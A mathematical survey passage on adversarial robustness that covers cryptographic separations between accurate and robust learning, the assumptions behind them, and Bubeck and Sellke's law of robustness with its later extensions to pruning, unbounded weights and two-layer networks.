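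$$\big(m,\ \mathrm{Enc}(m)+Q\big),\qquad \text{label}=\langle m,P\rangle .$$

An accurate classifier reads the plain copy of $m$ and needs only $P$. An adversary can overwrite the plain copy, so a robust classifier has to subtract $Q$ from the masked copy and correct the errors to recover $m$.

Suppose the code turns a message of 200 symbols into 1,000 symbols and corrects up to 400 errors. The adversary may change 400 symbols of the input. It replaces all 200 symbols of the plain message with random ones and puts random symbols in 200 places of the masked copy. A classifier that knows $Q$ still recovers $m$ exactly. The masked copy looks like random noise to a classifier that knows too little of $Q$, so that classifier can only guess the label.

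Learning $Q$ is easy because unperturbed training examples include $m$ in plain form. The learner encodes $m$ and subtracts the result from the masked copy to get $Q$. The only difficulty is that $Q$ takes up space. If a pseudorandom generator produced $Q$ from another seed of $\lambda$ bits, a learner with unlimited time could find that seed and store it instead of $Q$, but a fast learner could not find it, for the same reason as before.

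In this form, the inputs are as long as the hidden strings, and $Q$ is only a few times as long as $P$ because a coded message is only a few times as long as the original. Garg and colleagues remove both limits by adding to each input two short random strings, protected by error-correcting codes, that select which positions of $P$ and $Q$ apply to it. The hidden strings can then be far longer than any input, and $Q$ far longer than $P$. A model that lacks much of $P$ or $Q$ will almost always lack much of the part selected from it too.

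Write $\beta$ for the length of $Q$. Garg and colleagues' theorem allows any polynomials in $\lambda$ with $n<\alpha<\beta$, where $n$ is roughly the length of an input, and their example sets $n=\lambda^{0.1}$, $\alpha=\lambda^5$ and $\beta=\lambda^{10}$. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the parameters needed are:

| Time allowed for training | Accurate model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
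| unlimited | $\lambda$ | $2\lambda$ |
| polynomial | $\alpha=\lambda^5$ | $\beta=\lambda^{10}$ |

In principle, then, robustness costs one extra seed. For a fast learner it multiplies the size of the model by $\lambda^5$.

The detailed theorems are slightly weaker than this summary. A fast learner fails to be accurate if its models have at most $\alpha/2$ bits, and robust if they have at most a constant times $\beta/\log\lambda$ bits. With $\alpha+\beta$ bits, a fast learner can be robust. As a milder example, take $\lambda=1{,}000$, $\alpha=\lambda^2$ and $\beta=\lambda^3$. Two seeds totaling 2,000 bits then describe a robust classifier, but a fast learner needs more than 500,000 bits to be accurate. About a billion bits are enough for it to be robust.

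The number of training examples grows with the model. To reduce the adversarial loss to $\epsilon$, the learner with unlimited time needs on the order of $\lambda/\epsilon$ examples, while the fast learner in the paper uses on the order of $(\alpha+\beta)/\epsilon$.

These bounds apply to a learner that must work for every choice of the hidden strings. For one fixed choice, a programmer who knew the seeds could write them into the code, leaving no parameters to learn. The small classifier also saves storage but not necessarily computation, because it must expand its seeds when it runs. The theorem therefore bounds a different quantity from Nakkiran's unconditional result, which concerns circuit size and running time.

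Garg and colleagues present their theorem as a computational counterpart to Bubeck and Sellke's parameter bound. They suggest it may explain why small networks, such as those with two layers, don't reach the robust accuracy of larger ones even when the small networks could represent a good classifier. If that is right, a failure to train a small robust network is weak evidence that none exists. The theorem doesn't show that this happens on real problems, and Garg and colleagues leave that question open.

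### When the adversary also has limited time

Adversarial loss counts an input as an error if any allowed change would make the model misclassify it, even if finding that change is computationally infeasible. In the other half of their paper, Garg and colleagues show that this convention can determine how large a robust model must be. They construct a task on which a model with a constant number of parameters is robust against every polynomial-time adversary, but robustness against an adversary with unlimited time requires on the order of $\alpha$ parameters.

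The task uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no fast algorithm can produce a valid signature for a different message. Each input contains its own label $b$, a signature of $b$ and the public key, with new keys for every input.

If an adversary changes $b$, the signature no longer matches, so a classifier can detect the tampering but can't yet recover the label. Garg and colleagues therefore protect $b$ and its signature with a list-decodable code. When there are too many errors to identify the original message, the decoder returns a short list that is certain to contain it. The classifier checks every signature on the list and returns the label with a valid one. A polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible chance of getting a forged label with a valid signature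 onto the list. This classifier needs no training examples and, in the detailed version of the theorem, no parameters.

An adversary with unlimited time can forge a signature for the opposite label. It encodes the forgery and copies a random half of the symbols into the input, so the result is equally close to the original and forged encodings. With a code that is 16% message and 84% redundancy, the adversary may change up to 60% of the symbols, so the limit allows this attack.

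The input also contains a backup copy of $b$, masked by an inner product with part of a hidden random string of $\alpha$ bits. A model that stores the hidden string can unmask the backup. Any model with at most $\alpha/2$ bits fails against the unlimited adversary, even if the learner also had unlimited time.

The result requires signed labels, and nobody signs labels for the contents of ordinary photographs. Limiting the adversary's computation also does not always remove the need for a larger model. In the task with $P$ and $Q$, the adversary only inserts random symbols, which takes almost no computation, so the larger model is necessary even against fast adversaries.

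### Tasks on which a larger model does not help

With $P$ and $Q$, a fast learner can still learn a robust classifier if it is allowed to output a large enough model. Degwekar and colleagues construct tasks on which no fast learner can do so, whatever the size of the model. One of these tasks replaces the hard function $g$ in their earlier task with a pseudorandom function. Such a function can be computed quickly with a short secret key, but no fast algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a random function.

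A classifier with the key built in is small and fast, and withstands changes to an eighth of the input's bits. A learner without the key sees the function's values only at the points in its training set, and those values don't help it predict the value at a new point. In Garg and colleagues' task, the learner can copy the hidden strings because their length is polynomial. A pseudorandom function has exponentially many values, so a learner storing them would run out of training examples and time long before it covered a useful share.

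This task improves on one by Bubeck and colleagues, which relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Their robust classifier handled only a constant number of flipped bits, because it tried every possible set of flips. A 1,000-bit string has about 166 million possible sets of three flips, but about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten.

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse result, that if a task has a fast robust classifier that no fast procedure can learn, then one-way functions exist. They would find it very surprising if a natural task, such as classifying images, gave rise to cryptography, and they suggest that algorithms nobody has found yet may be able to learn robust classifiers for such tasks. Their converse uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", in which a single fast adversary must defeat every fast learner. It also doesn't cover Garg and colleagues' tasks,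 where fast robust learning succeeds with a larger model.

### Whether the assumptions still stand

Both halves of Garg and colleagues' theorem, like the task with the pseudorandom function, depend only on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. If P equaled NP, a fast learner could find the seeds, since checking a seed against the examples is quick. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

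None of these theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some $c>0$. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, and doesn't give comparable speedups for NP problems in general. The algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, and one-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time attacks, so the refutation does not rule them out.

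Another of Degwekar and colleagues' tasks relies on the assumption that learning parity with noise or learning with errors is hard. Both problems amount to solving linear equations that contain small random errors. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of learning with errors in quasi-polynomial time, $n^{O(\log n)}$ in the simplest case, by using algebraic structure that the plain problem lacks. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems without this structure, and no better classical attack on those with or without it. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, attacks the plain problem on an ordinary computer, but only for some parameter ranges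 and in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$, which is again far from polynomial. CIRG's assessment does not address learning parity with noise.

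## The law of robustness and why smooth fitting takes more parameters

The law of robustness applies whenever the labels contain random errors. It limits how smooth a function with few parameters can be if it fits those errors. Complexity here means the number of parameters, and the Lipschitz constant is a proxy for robustness. The law doesn't require a specially designed task, unlike the results of Nakkiran and Garg et al., which rely on tasks built around a hard function or a hidden string.

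### One neuron per example

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured the law for networks of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

which have $m$ neurons and a fixed nonlinearity $\psi$ such as the ReLU. Their data are pure noise. The $n$ inputs are random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a fair coin decides whether each label is $+1$ or $-1$. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every network of this form that fits all $n$ labels satisfies

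$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\sqrt{n/m}$$

for some constant $c>0$.

A smooth fit to such data exists. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly orthogonal, so they lie about $\sqrt2$ apart, and with high probability no two are closer than 1. A function can therefore go from $+1$ at one example to $-1$ at another with a slope of at most 2. A network can do nearly as well with one neuron per example. The neuron $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9)$ outputs 1 at $x_i$ and 0 outside a small cap around it, and the caps of different examples do not overlap. The sum of these neurons, each multiplied by its example's label, fits all the data with a Lipschitz constant of 10.

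If slope doesn't matter, about $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit the labels, because each neuron has about $d$ weights to adjust. The conjecture implies that a network this small has a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$. For 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, about ten neurons can fit the labels, but with a slope of about 32. Keeping the slope to constant order takes about 10,000 neurons.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture for $n$ close to $d$, and this case shows why small networks are steep. A network with $m$ neurons depends on its input only through the $m$ products $w_j\cdot x$, so moving the input in any of the other $d-m$ directions doesn't change the output. Two examples with opposite labels are about $\sqrt2$ apart, but only about $\sqrt{2m/d}$ apart in the directions that affect the output. The output has to change by 2 over that distance, which takes a slope of $\sqrt{2d/m}$,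 or about 14 for ten neurons in 1,000 dimensions. This argument gives the same slope however many examples there are, so it cannot prove the conjecture for larger $n$.

They also trained ReLU networks to memorize random labels, and used the largest gradient at 1,000 random inputs as a substitute for the Lipschitz constant. With $n = 10{,}000$ examples and dimension $d$ up to 5,000, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant as $d$ increased when the network had one neuron per example, but grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ when it had $10n/d$ neurons. These results agree well with the conjecture, but a sample of gradients can miss the steepest point, and training may not have found the smoothest possible networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, has since proved the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise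 linear networks.

### The theorem of Bubeck and Sellke

A two-layer network with $m$ neurons has about $p=md$ parameters, so $\sqrt{n/m}$ is the same as $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound of this second form for nearly any kind of model, including deep networks. From here on, $\varepsilon$ no longer means the perturbation radius. It is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. The theorem assumes the following:

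- The examples $(x_i,y_i)$ are $n$ independent draws from one distribution, with $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions and $y_i$ between $-1$ and 1.
- The model class has $p$ real parameters, each no larger than some fixed power of $n$ and $d$. A small change in the parameters changes the output by at most a similar power times the size of the change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or their distribution is a mixture of at most about $n/\log n$ distributions that do.
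- The noise level $\sigma^2=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\big]$ is positive, so the inputs do not fully determine the labels.

Then, with high probability over the data, every function $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. This is the later form of the bound, which Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) restate in *No Free Prune*. The 2021 conference paper has $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon/\sigma$, which is weaker when the noise is small.

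Suppose labels are $\pm1$ and a random 10% of them are wrong. The average label at a given input is then 0.8 or $-0.8$, so the noise level is $1-0.64=0.36$ and $\sigma=0.6$. A function that fits every label exactly has zero training error, so $\varepsilon=0.36$ and $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.6$. For coin-flip labels, $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is 1.

The theorem applies to squared error and real-valued scores. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (2024) extends the law to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues prove a version for classifiers that also requires on the order of $nd$ parameters.

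### Isoperimetry

A distribution in $d$ dimensions satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t\ge0$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

This condition means that a smooth function is nearly constant on almost all of the distribution. Gaussian inputs with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, which have length close to 1, satisfy the condition with $c=1$. In 1,000 dimensions, a function with slope at most 1 differs from its mean by more than 0.1 on at most 1.3% of these inputs, and by more than 0.2 on at most four in a billion. The same property explains why random noise moves an input so little in any one direction.

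Data that form two distant clusters violate isoperimetry, since a smooth function can equal 1 on one cluster and $-1$ on the other, and so never be near its mean of 0. The theorem therefore allows mixtures, where each cluster only has to satisfy isoperimetry by itself. A smooth function may then take a different value on each cluster but hardly varies within one. The number of clusters has to stay well below the number of examples, because the proof relies on the noise averaging out within each cluster.

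### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

The idea of the proof is clearest for coin-flip labels and an exact fit. Choose one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data, and suppose its mean is zero or less. To equal $+1$ at an input, $f$ must lie at least 1 above its mean, which has a probability of at most $2\exp(-d/(2cL^2))$. About half of the examples have the label $+1$, and $f$ has to hit all of them. If $L$ is well below $\sqrt d$, the chance of this is about

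$$\Big(2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}\Big)^{n/2}\approx e^{-nd/(4cL^2)},$$

or $\exp(-nd/L^2)$ if we ignore the constant. If the mean is positive, the same holds for the label $-1$. With $d=1{,}000$, $c=1$ and $L=5$, the chance is only about four in a billion for each example on the unlikely side.

The calculation assumes that both labels are common. If every label were $+1$, a constant function would fit perfectly. But this event is unlikely and depends only on the labels, so its probability is counted once, however many functions the class contains.

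If the class has $N$ functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate chances,

$$N\,e^{-nd/L^2}=\exp\!\big(\log N-nd/L^2\big).$$

This is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A class that contains a smooth fit must therefore satisfy $L\gtrsim\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.

A class with real-valued parameters has infinitely many members, but we can round each parameter to a fine grid without changing the output much. If each parameter has a range of $W$ and the grid has spacing $\eta$, there are about $(W/\eta)^p=\exp(p\log(W/\eta))$ rounded functions, so $\log N$ is $p$ times a logarithm. The assumption that parameters have polynomial size keeps this logarithm small. Networks that store each weight in 32 bits need no rounding, because there are at most $2^{32p}$ of them, or about $e^{22p}$. Replacing $\log N$ with $p$ gives $L\gtrsim\sqrt{nd/p}$.

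The argument still has a gap, because rounding might turn a smooth function into a steep one. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) closes this gap by choosing the representatives from among the smooth functions, so that every smooth function in the class has a smooth representative close to it.

The factor $d$ comes entirely from smoothness. A steep function that takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$ matches each coin flip with probability one half, so it fits all $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and the same counting argument requires only about $n$ parameters. A smooth function has a much lower chance of fitting them all, $e^{-nd/L^2}$, so the class must contain many more functions before one of them is likely to fit. For inputs that need not satisfy isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound on $L$ of only $\sqrt{n/p}$.

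### From coin flips to ordinary labels

Most labels are partly predictable, so write $y_i=g(x_i)+z_i$, where $g(x)$ is the average label at $x$ and $z_i$ is noise with mean zero. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2-\frac2n\sum_i z_i\,(f(x_i)-g(x_i))+\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

On the right-hand side, the first term is never negative and the last is close to $\sigma^2$. For the total to be as low as $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, the middle sum must be large, which means that $\frac1n\sum_i z_i(f(x_i)-g(x_i))$ is at least about $\varepsilon/2$. The function $g$ does not depend on the noise in the sample, so the average of $z_i\,g(x_i)$ is close to zero. The outputs of $f$ must therefore be correlated with the noise:

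$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i f(x_i)\gtrsim\frac\varepsilon2 .$$

For a smooth $f$ chosen in advance, this is very unlikely. Subtracting the mean of $f$ from its outputs changes the average very little, because the noise itself averages to nearly zero. By isoperimetry, what remains of $f(x_i)$ is typically no larger than $L/\sqrt d$. Multiplied by noise of size $\sigma$, it gives terms of size $\sigma L/\sqrt d$ with mean zero, and the average of $n$ such terms is typically $\sigma L/\sqrt{nd}$. To reach $\varepsilon/2$, it must be $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd}/(2\sigma L)$ times its typical size, and the chance of that is roughly

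$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon^2\,nd}{8\,\sigma^2L^2}\Big).$$

Comparing this with the number of functions, which is about $e^p$ if we ignore a logarithmic factor in the exponent, gives $L\gtrsim(\varepsilon/\sigma)\sqrt{nd/p}$. A rigorous proof needs more care with rare large values. The conference paper instead uses $|z_i|\le2$, so $\sigma$ does not appear in its bound.

### The bound in numbers

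Take 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions with coin-flip labels, so that $nd=10^8$. If we drop constants and logarithms, the bound gives:

| Parameters | Parameters per example | Lipschitz constant at least about | Safe radius at margin 1 at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 1 | 32 | 0.03 |
| $10^6$ | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| $10^7$ | 100 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| $10^8$ | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and the inputs have a length of about 1. Making the function ten times smoother takes a hundred times as many parameters.

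The constants matter a great deal at these sizes. Peter gives the bound in full as

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},$$

where $Q$ is $p$ times a logarithm that is at least 3.8, plus a small term for the probability of failure. With $10^5$ parameters, this guarantees a Lipschitz constant of only about 0.03, which is no information at all, because any function that fits both $+1$ and $-1$ at points $\sqrt2$ apart has a slope of at least $\sqrt2$. With one parameter per example, the guarantee exceeds 1 only above about a million dimensions. Peter does not claim that the constants are the best possible. The table therefore shows how the bound scales, and no proof yet supports its individual entries.

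### Networks that nearly reach the bound

For most of this range, some class of functions comes close to the bound, so no general theorem could prove that many more parameters are needed. At the smooth end, we can fit the data by centering a bump on each training point $x_i$. The bump equals $y_i$ at $x_i$ and falls steadily to zero at distance 1/2. Random points on the sphere are at least 1 apart, so the bumps do not overlap, and their sum fits all the labels with a slope of 2. Describing this sum takes $d$ coordinates and one label per example, which is $n(d+1)$ parameters, or 100.1 million for the data in the table.

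Bubeck and Sellke trace the rest of the curve by first projecting the inputs onto a fixed subspace with $p/n$ dimensions. Nobody has to learn the subspace, so it costs no parameters, and each bump now needs only about $p/n$ coordinates. But the projection shortens distances by a factor of about $\sqrt{(p/n)/d}$, so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper by the same factor, which gives a slope of order

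$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{p/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

With ten million parameters, the subspace has 100 dimensions and typical distances shrink from 1.4 to about 0.45. The construction breaks down close to one parameter per example, because the subspace is then a line, on which 100,000 points lie far too close together. The subspace therefore needs at least on the order of $\log n$ dimensions.

A sum of bumps makes a poor classifier because its score is zero except near the training examples. The construction shows only that $nd$ parameters are enough to memorize labels smoothly.

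### Accuracy without fitting the noise

A classifier can be accurate and robust without fitting the noise in its training labels, and the theorem places no limit on such a classifier. Suppose the inputs form two Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions, centered on a unit vector $u$ and its opposite $-u$, with variance $1/1{,}000$ in each coordinate. The correct label is $+1$ for one cluster and $-1$ for the other, but 10,000 of the 100,000 training labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A linear classifier that returns the sign of $u\cdot x$ has 1,000 parameters. It identifies the cluster of practically every new input, and for 99.9% of them no change of $\ell_2$ length below 0.9 alters its answer. The score $0.8\,u\cdot x$ has a squared error of almost exactly 0.36, the noise level, so it does not meet the theorem's condition.

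If the classifier must also reproduce the 10,000 wrong labels, one can add a bump at each of those examples that reverses the sign of the score there. With bumps of radius 1/2 in all 1,000 dimensions, this takes about ten million parameters. A much smaller classifier results from first projecting the inputs onto 20 dimensions and using bumps of radius 0.05, which takes about 211,000 parameters. The three classifiers compare as follows, if we count an answer as right when it matches the input's cluster:

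| Classifier | Parameters | Fits the wrong labels? | Standard loss | Adversarial loss at $\ell_2$ radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1,000 | no | about 0% | about 0% |
| linear with bumps in 20 dimensions | 211,000 | yes | about 0% | nearly 100% |
| linear with bumps in 1,000 dimensions | 10 million | yes | about 0% | about 0% |

In 20 dimensions, the projected inputs lie so close together that a change of length 0.1 can move almost any new input into a bump. In 1,000 dimensions, a new input is more than 1 away from every bump's center, so the adversary cannot move it into a bump. Among classifiers that fit the wrong labels, the larger one is therefore far more robust, as one would expect from the law. But the linear classifier is just as robust as the largest one with a ten-thousandth of the parameters, and fitting the wrong labels brought no benefit on new inputs.

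Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that classifies everything perfectly, in which case no lower bound on the size of the class could hold. They think a version of the law without noise may be true, but that it would have to take the training algorithm into account. Anyone applying the theorem also has to determine what counts as noise in a set of photographs and how many dimensions such data really have.

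Even for a network that does fit the noise, the theorem bounds only its steepest slope. In the example, shrinking the bumps in 1,000 dimensions from radius 1/2 to 0.01 would make the score fifty times steeper without making it easier to attack, because new inputs are far from the bumps. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its squared gradient, averaged over inputs, is exponentially small. The classifier with bumps in 20 dimensions is fragile because its steep regions are close to ordinary inputs.

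### The law as a limit on overfitting

No function can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, because the noise is unpredictable. A training error below $\sigma^2$ therefore always indicates overfitting, and the law limits how much a smooth function with few parameters can overfit. For this reason, Bubeck and Sellke also present their result as an improved generalization bound, which limits how far a model's loss on new data can exceed its training loss.

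Such bounds often use the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, which measures how well the class can fit random signs. Each of the $n$ training inputs $x_i$ gets a random sign $s_i$, and the complexity is the largest value of $\frac1n\sum_i s_if(x_i)$ over functions $f$ in the class, averaged over the signs. For the usual losses, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most of that order. For a fixed function with outputs between $-1$ and 1, the sum is typically no larger than $1/\sqrt n$. For the best function in a class with $p$ parameters, it is about $\sqrt{p/n}$, up to logarithms.

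If every function in the class has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the outputs vary by only about $L/\sqrt d$ around their mean, and the Rademacher complexity falls to the order of

$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\;L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\Big\}.$$

The term $1/\sqrt n$ comes from the means, which isoperimetry does not restrict. With a million parameters, 100,000 examples and 1,000 dimensions, the ordinary estimate $\sqrt{p/n}$ is about 3.2, which is too large to be useful for outputs between $-1$ and 1. For functions with a slope of at most 1, the new estimate is 0.1. The training error of a model with this slope limit cannot fall far below the noise level, even though the model has ten parameters for every example.

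On this reading, the law is a reason to keep models smooth and avoid fitting the noise, but not by itself a reason to use larger models. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and that earlier experiments with early stopping support this idea.

### Compressing a large robust network

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. It does not let the student avoid the law, because the bound holds for every function in the student's class at once, however its parameters were found. Suppose the teacher has $10^8$ parameters and fits the coin-flip labels in the earlier table with a slope of about 1. A student with $10^6$ parameters that reproduces the teacher's outputs on the training examples also fits those labels, so it must have a slope of about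 10, ignoring constants.

The student can remain smooth if it does not copy what the teacher memorized. In the two-cluster example, distilling the ten-million-parameter classifier into the linear one would discard all 10,000 wrong labels and lose no robust accuracy on new inputs. The law therefore does not rule out small robust students, though it does imply that compressing a smooth fit to noise makes it steeper.

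Pruning, which deletes most of a trained network's weights, is a more delicate case. The theorem assumes a class of functions fixed before anyone sees the data, whereas the choice of which weights to keep usually depends on the data and can store information about them. Kumar and colleagues proved that the law still holds for pruned networks if one replaces $p$ with an effective parameter count, which is of the order of

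$$(\text{number of weights kept})+(\text{information that the choice of weights contains about the data}),$$

up to logarithms. If the choice ignores the data, only the remaining weights count. There are about $2^{286{,}000}$ ways to keep 50,000 weights out of a million, so the choice can contain at most 286,000 bits of information. At most, this raises the effective count from 50,000 to about 336,000 and lowers the bound on the slope by a factor of 2.6. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this extra capacity is why networks pruned after training outperform equally sparse networks pruned before it.

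## Where the law of robustness holds and where it fails

The law of robustness assumes that a model's weights have moderate size, that smooth functions barely vary over most inputs, and that the model fits noisy labels with real-valued outputs. Each assumption limits how far the law applies to practical classifiers, though later work has relaxed all of them to some extent. The law also gives only a necessary condition. A smooth fit to noise requires about $nd$ parameters, but a model with that many parameters may not be smooth.

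### Weights of unlimited size

The proof of the law relies on counting the functions in a class, and this count is infinite if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a single real parameter can then replace a whole network. For example, we could list all smooth functions on a bounded region, up to a small error, and use the parameter to pick one from the list. This one-parameter class contains a smooth fit to any data that a smooth function can fit.

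They also built a counterexample, a three-layer neural network. The signs of the $d$ coordinates divide the unit sphere into $2^d$ cells, which can be labeled $+1$ or $-1$ in $2^{2^d}$ ways. The network contains a fixed block of neurons for each labeling, and its only adjustable weight, $a$, selects the block. Between neighboring cells the output changes gradually across a slab about $1/(50\,d^{3/2})$ wide, so the slope is of order $d^{3/2}$. If there are at most $2^d/100$ random examples, most of them have a cell to themselves. With high probability, some value of $a$ therefore fits at least three quarters of the labels, even if the labels are coin flips.

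For a trillion examples in 100 dimensions, the law with $p=1$ would require a slope of about $\sqrt{nd}=10^7$, but this network has a slope of about $10^5$.

The weight $a$ can be as large as $2^{2^d}$, which takes $2^d$ bits to write down. A smaller version of the construction needs only about $n2^n$ blocks, so $a$ has about $n$ bits, roughly one for each label it encodes. The contradiction with the law disappears if we count bits instead of real-valued parameters. The activation function is also artificial. It comes from a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, and Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to describe it explicitly. They leave open whether three-layer ReLU networks can violate the law in the same way.

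Even with weights of moderate size, depth weakens the guarantee, because the effects of the weights multiply from layer to layer. For a network with $D$ layers, Bubeck and Sellke obtain

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}},$$

so the bound for a network with 100 layers is a tenth of the bound for a shallow one with equally many parameters. The factor $D$ all but vanishes if the product of the layers' norms stays below a fixed power of $n$ and $d$. They know of no deep network that benefits from the weaker bound. The law also has a version for sparse models. If every model in the class has at most $s$ nonzero weights, $s\log p$ takes the place of $p$, and Kumar, Luo and Sellke's effective parameter count refines this for pruned networks.

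### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

Two-layer networks are the case for which Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj originally conjectured the law, with no limit on the weights. Shmalo proved their bound up to one logarithm for every activation that is continuous and piecewise linear. For a ReLU network with $m$ neurons that fits the labels to $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log(C(m+1)nd/\varepsilon)}}.$$

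The inputs can be Gaussian or uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions. For ten neurons, 10,000 examples and 1,000 dimensions, the conjectured slope was about 32. Ignoring constants, the logarithm lowers this to about 7.

The proof depends on a property of ReLU units. After merging units that bend along the same hyperplane, we can write the network as

$$f(x)=v\cdot x+c+\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x-t_j),$$

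where each $u_j$ has length 1 and each unit bends along its own hyperplane, $u_j\cdot x=t_j$. Shmalo's key lemma is that $|\alpha_j|\le 2L$ for every $j$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$ on a ball that these hyperplanes cross.

To see why, pick a point on one hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Such a point exists because two different hyperplanes intersect only in a set of lower dimension. Near this point, every other unit is linear, so if we cross the hyperplane at a right angle, the slope of $f$ changes from $\beta$ to $\beta+\alpha_j$. Both slopes lie between $-L$ and $L$, so their difference $\alpha_j$ is at most $2L$ in absolute value.

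Large weights in a ReLU network therefore either cancel exactly, in which case merging removes them, or make the network steep somewhere. For example, the two units in

$$10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-10^{-6})$$

nearly cancel, and the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1. But it climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of a million. A smooth network's merged weights are bounded, so its functions can again be counted on a grid, and the rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke.

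On a sphere, the lemma becomes $|\alpha_j|\sqrt{1-t_j^2}\le2L$, because the sphere may cross the hyperplane at a shallow angle. The lemma fails on a circle, because a line meets the circle in only two points and other units may bend at those same points.

The lemma also fails for smooth activations. The two tanh neurons in

$$10^6\tanh(z+10^{-6})-10^6\tanh(z)$$

have equally large weights, but their sum is almost exactly the derivative of tanh, whose slope never exceeds 0.77. Huge weights can thus produce a gentle function without canceling exactly, and bounding the slope no longer bounds the weights.

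Shmalo gives an argument for very narrow networks that works with any Lipschitz activation. A network with $m$ neurons and a linear term depends on at most $m+1$ directions of the input. With many examples and so few directions, some examples with opposite labels lie close together along those directions. This proves the conjectured bound for one, two and three neurons if $n$ exceeds $d$ by a logarithmic factor and $d$ is not very small. The conjecture remains largely open for wider networks with smooth activations and unlimited weights. The theorem of Bubeck and Sellke already covers such networks when their weights are of ordinary size.

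Even for ReLU networks, nobody has shown that the two-layer bound is the best possible in the middle of its range. Shmalo constructs an exact fit with slope below 5, using $2n$ neurons in high enough dimension. It is unknown whether networks with far fewer than $n$ neurons can achieve a slope as low as about $\sqrt{n/m}$.

### Inputs without isoperimetry

The factor $d$ in the law comes from isoperimetry, and for some inputs that factor disappears. Suppose each input is one word from a vocabulary of a million, represented by a vector with a 1 in that word's position and 0 in every other. We draw 1,000 words at random and label each by a coin flip. Almost all of the words are different, and any two different words are $\sqrt2$ apart. A model can store the position and label of each training word, then output the stored label near that word and zero near all others. This takes only 2,000 numbers,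 while $nd$ is a billion, and the model's slope is at most about 2. This is possible because the distribution consists of a million separate points, on which a smooth function can take unrelated values.

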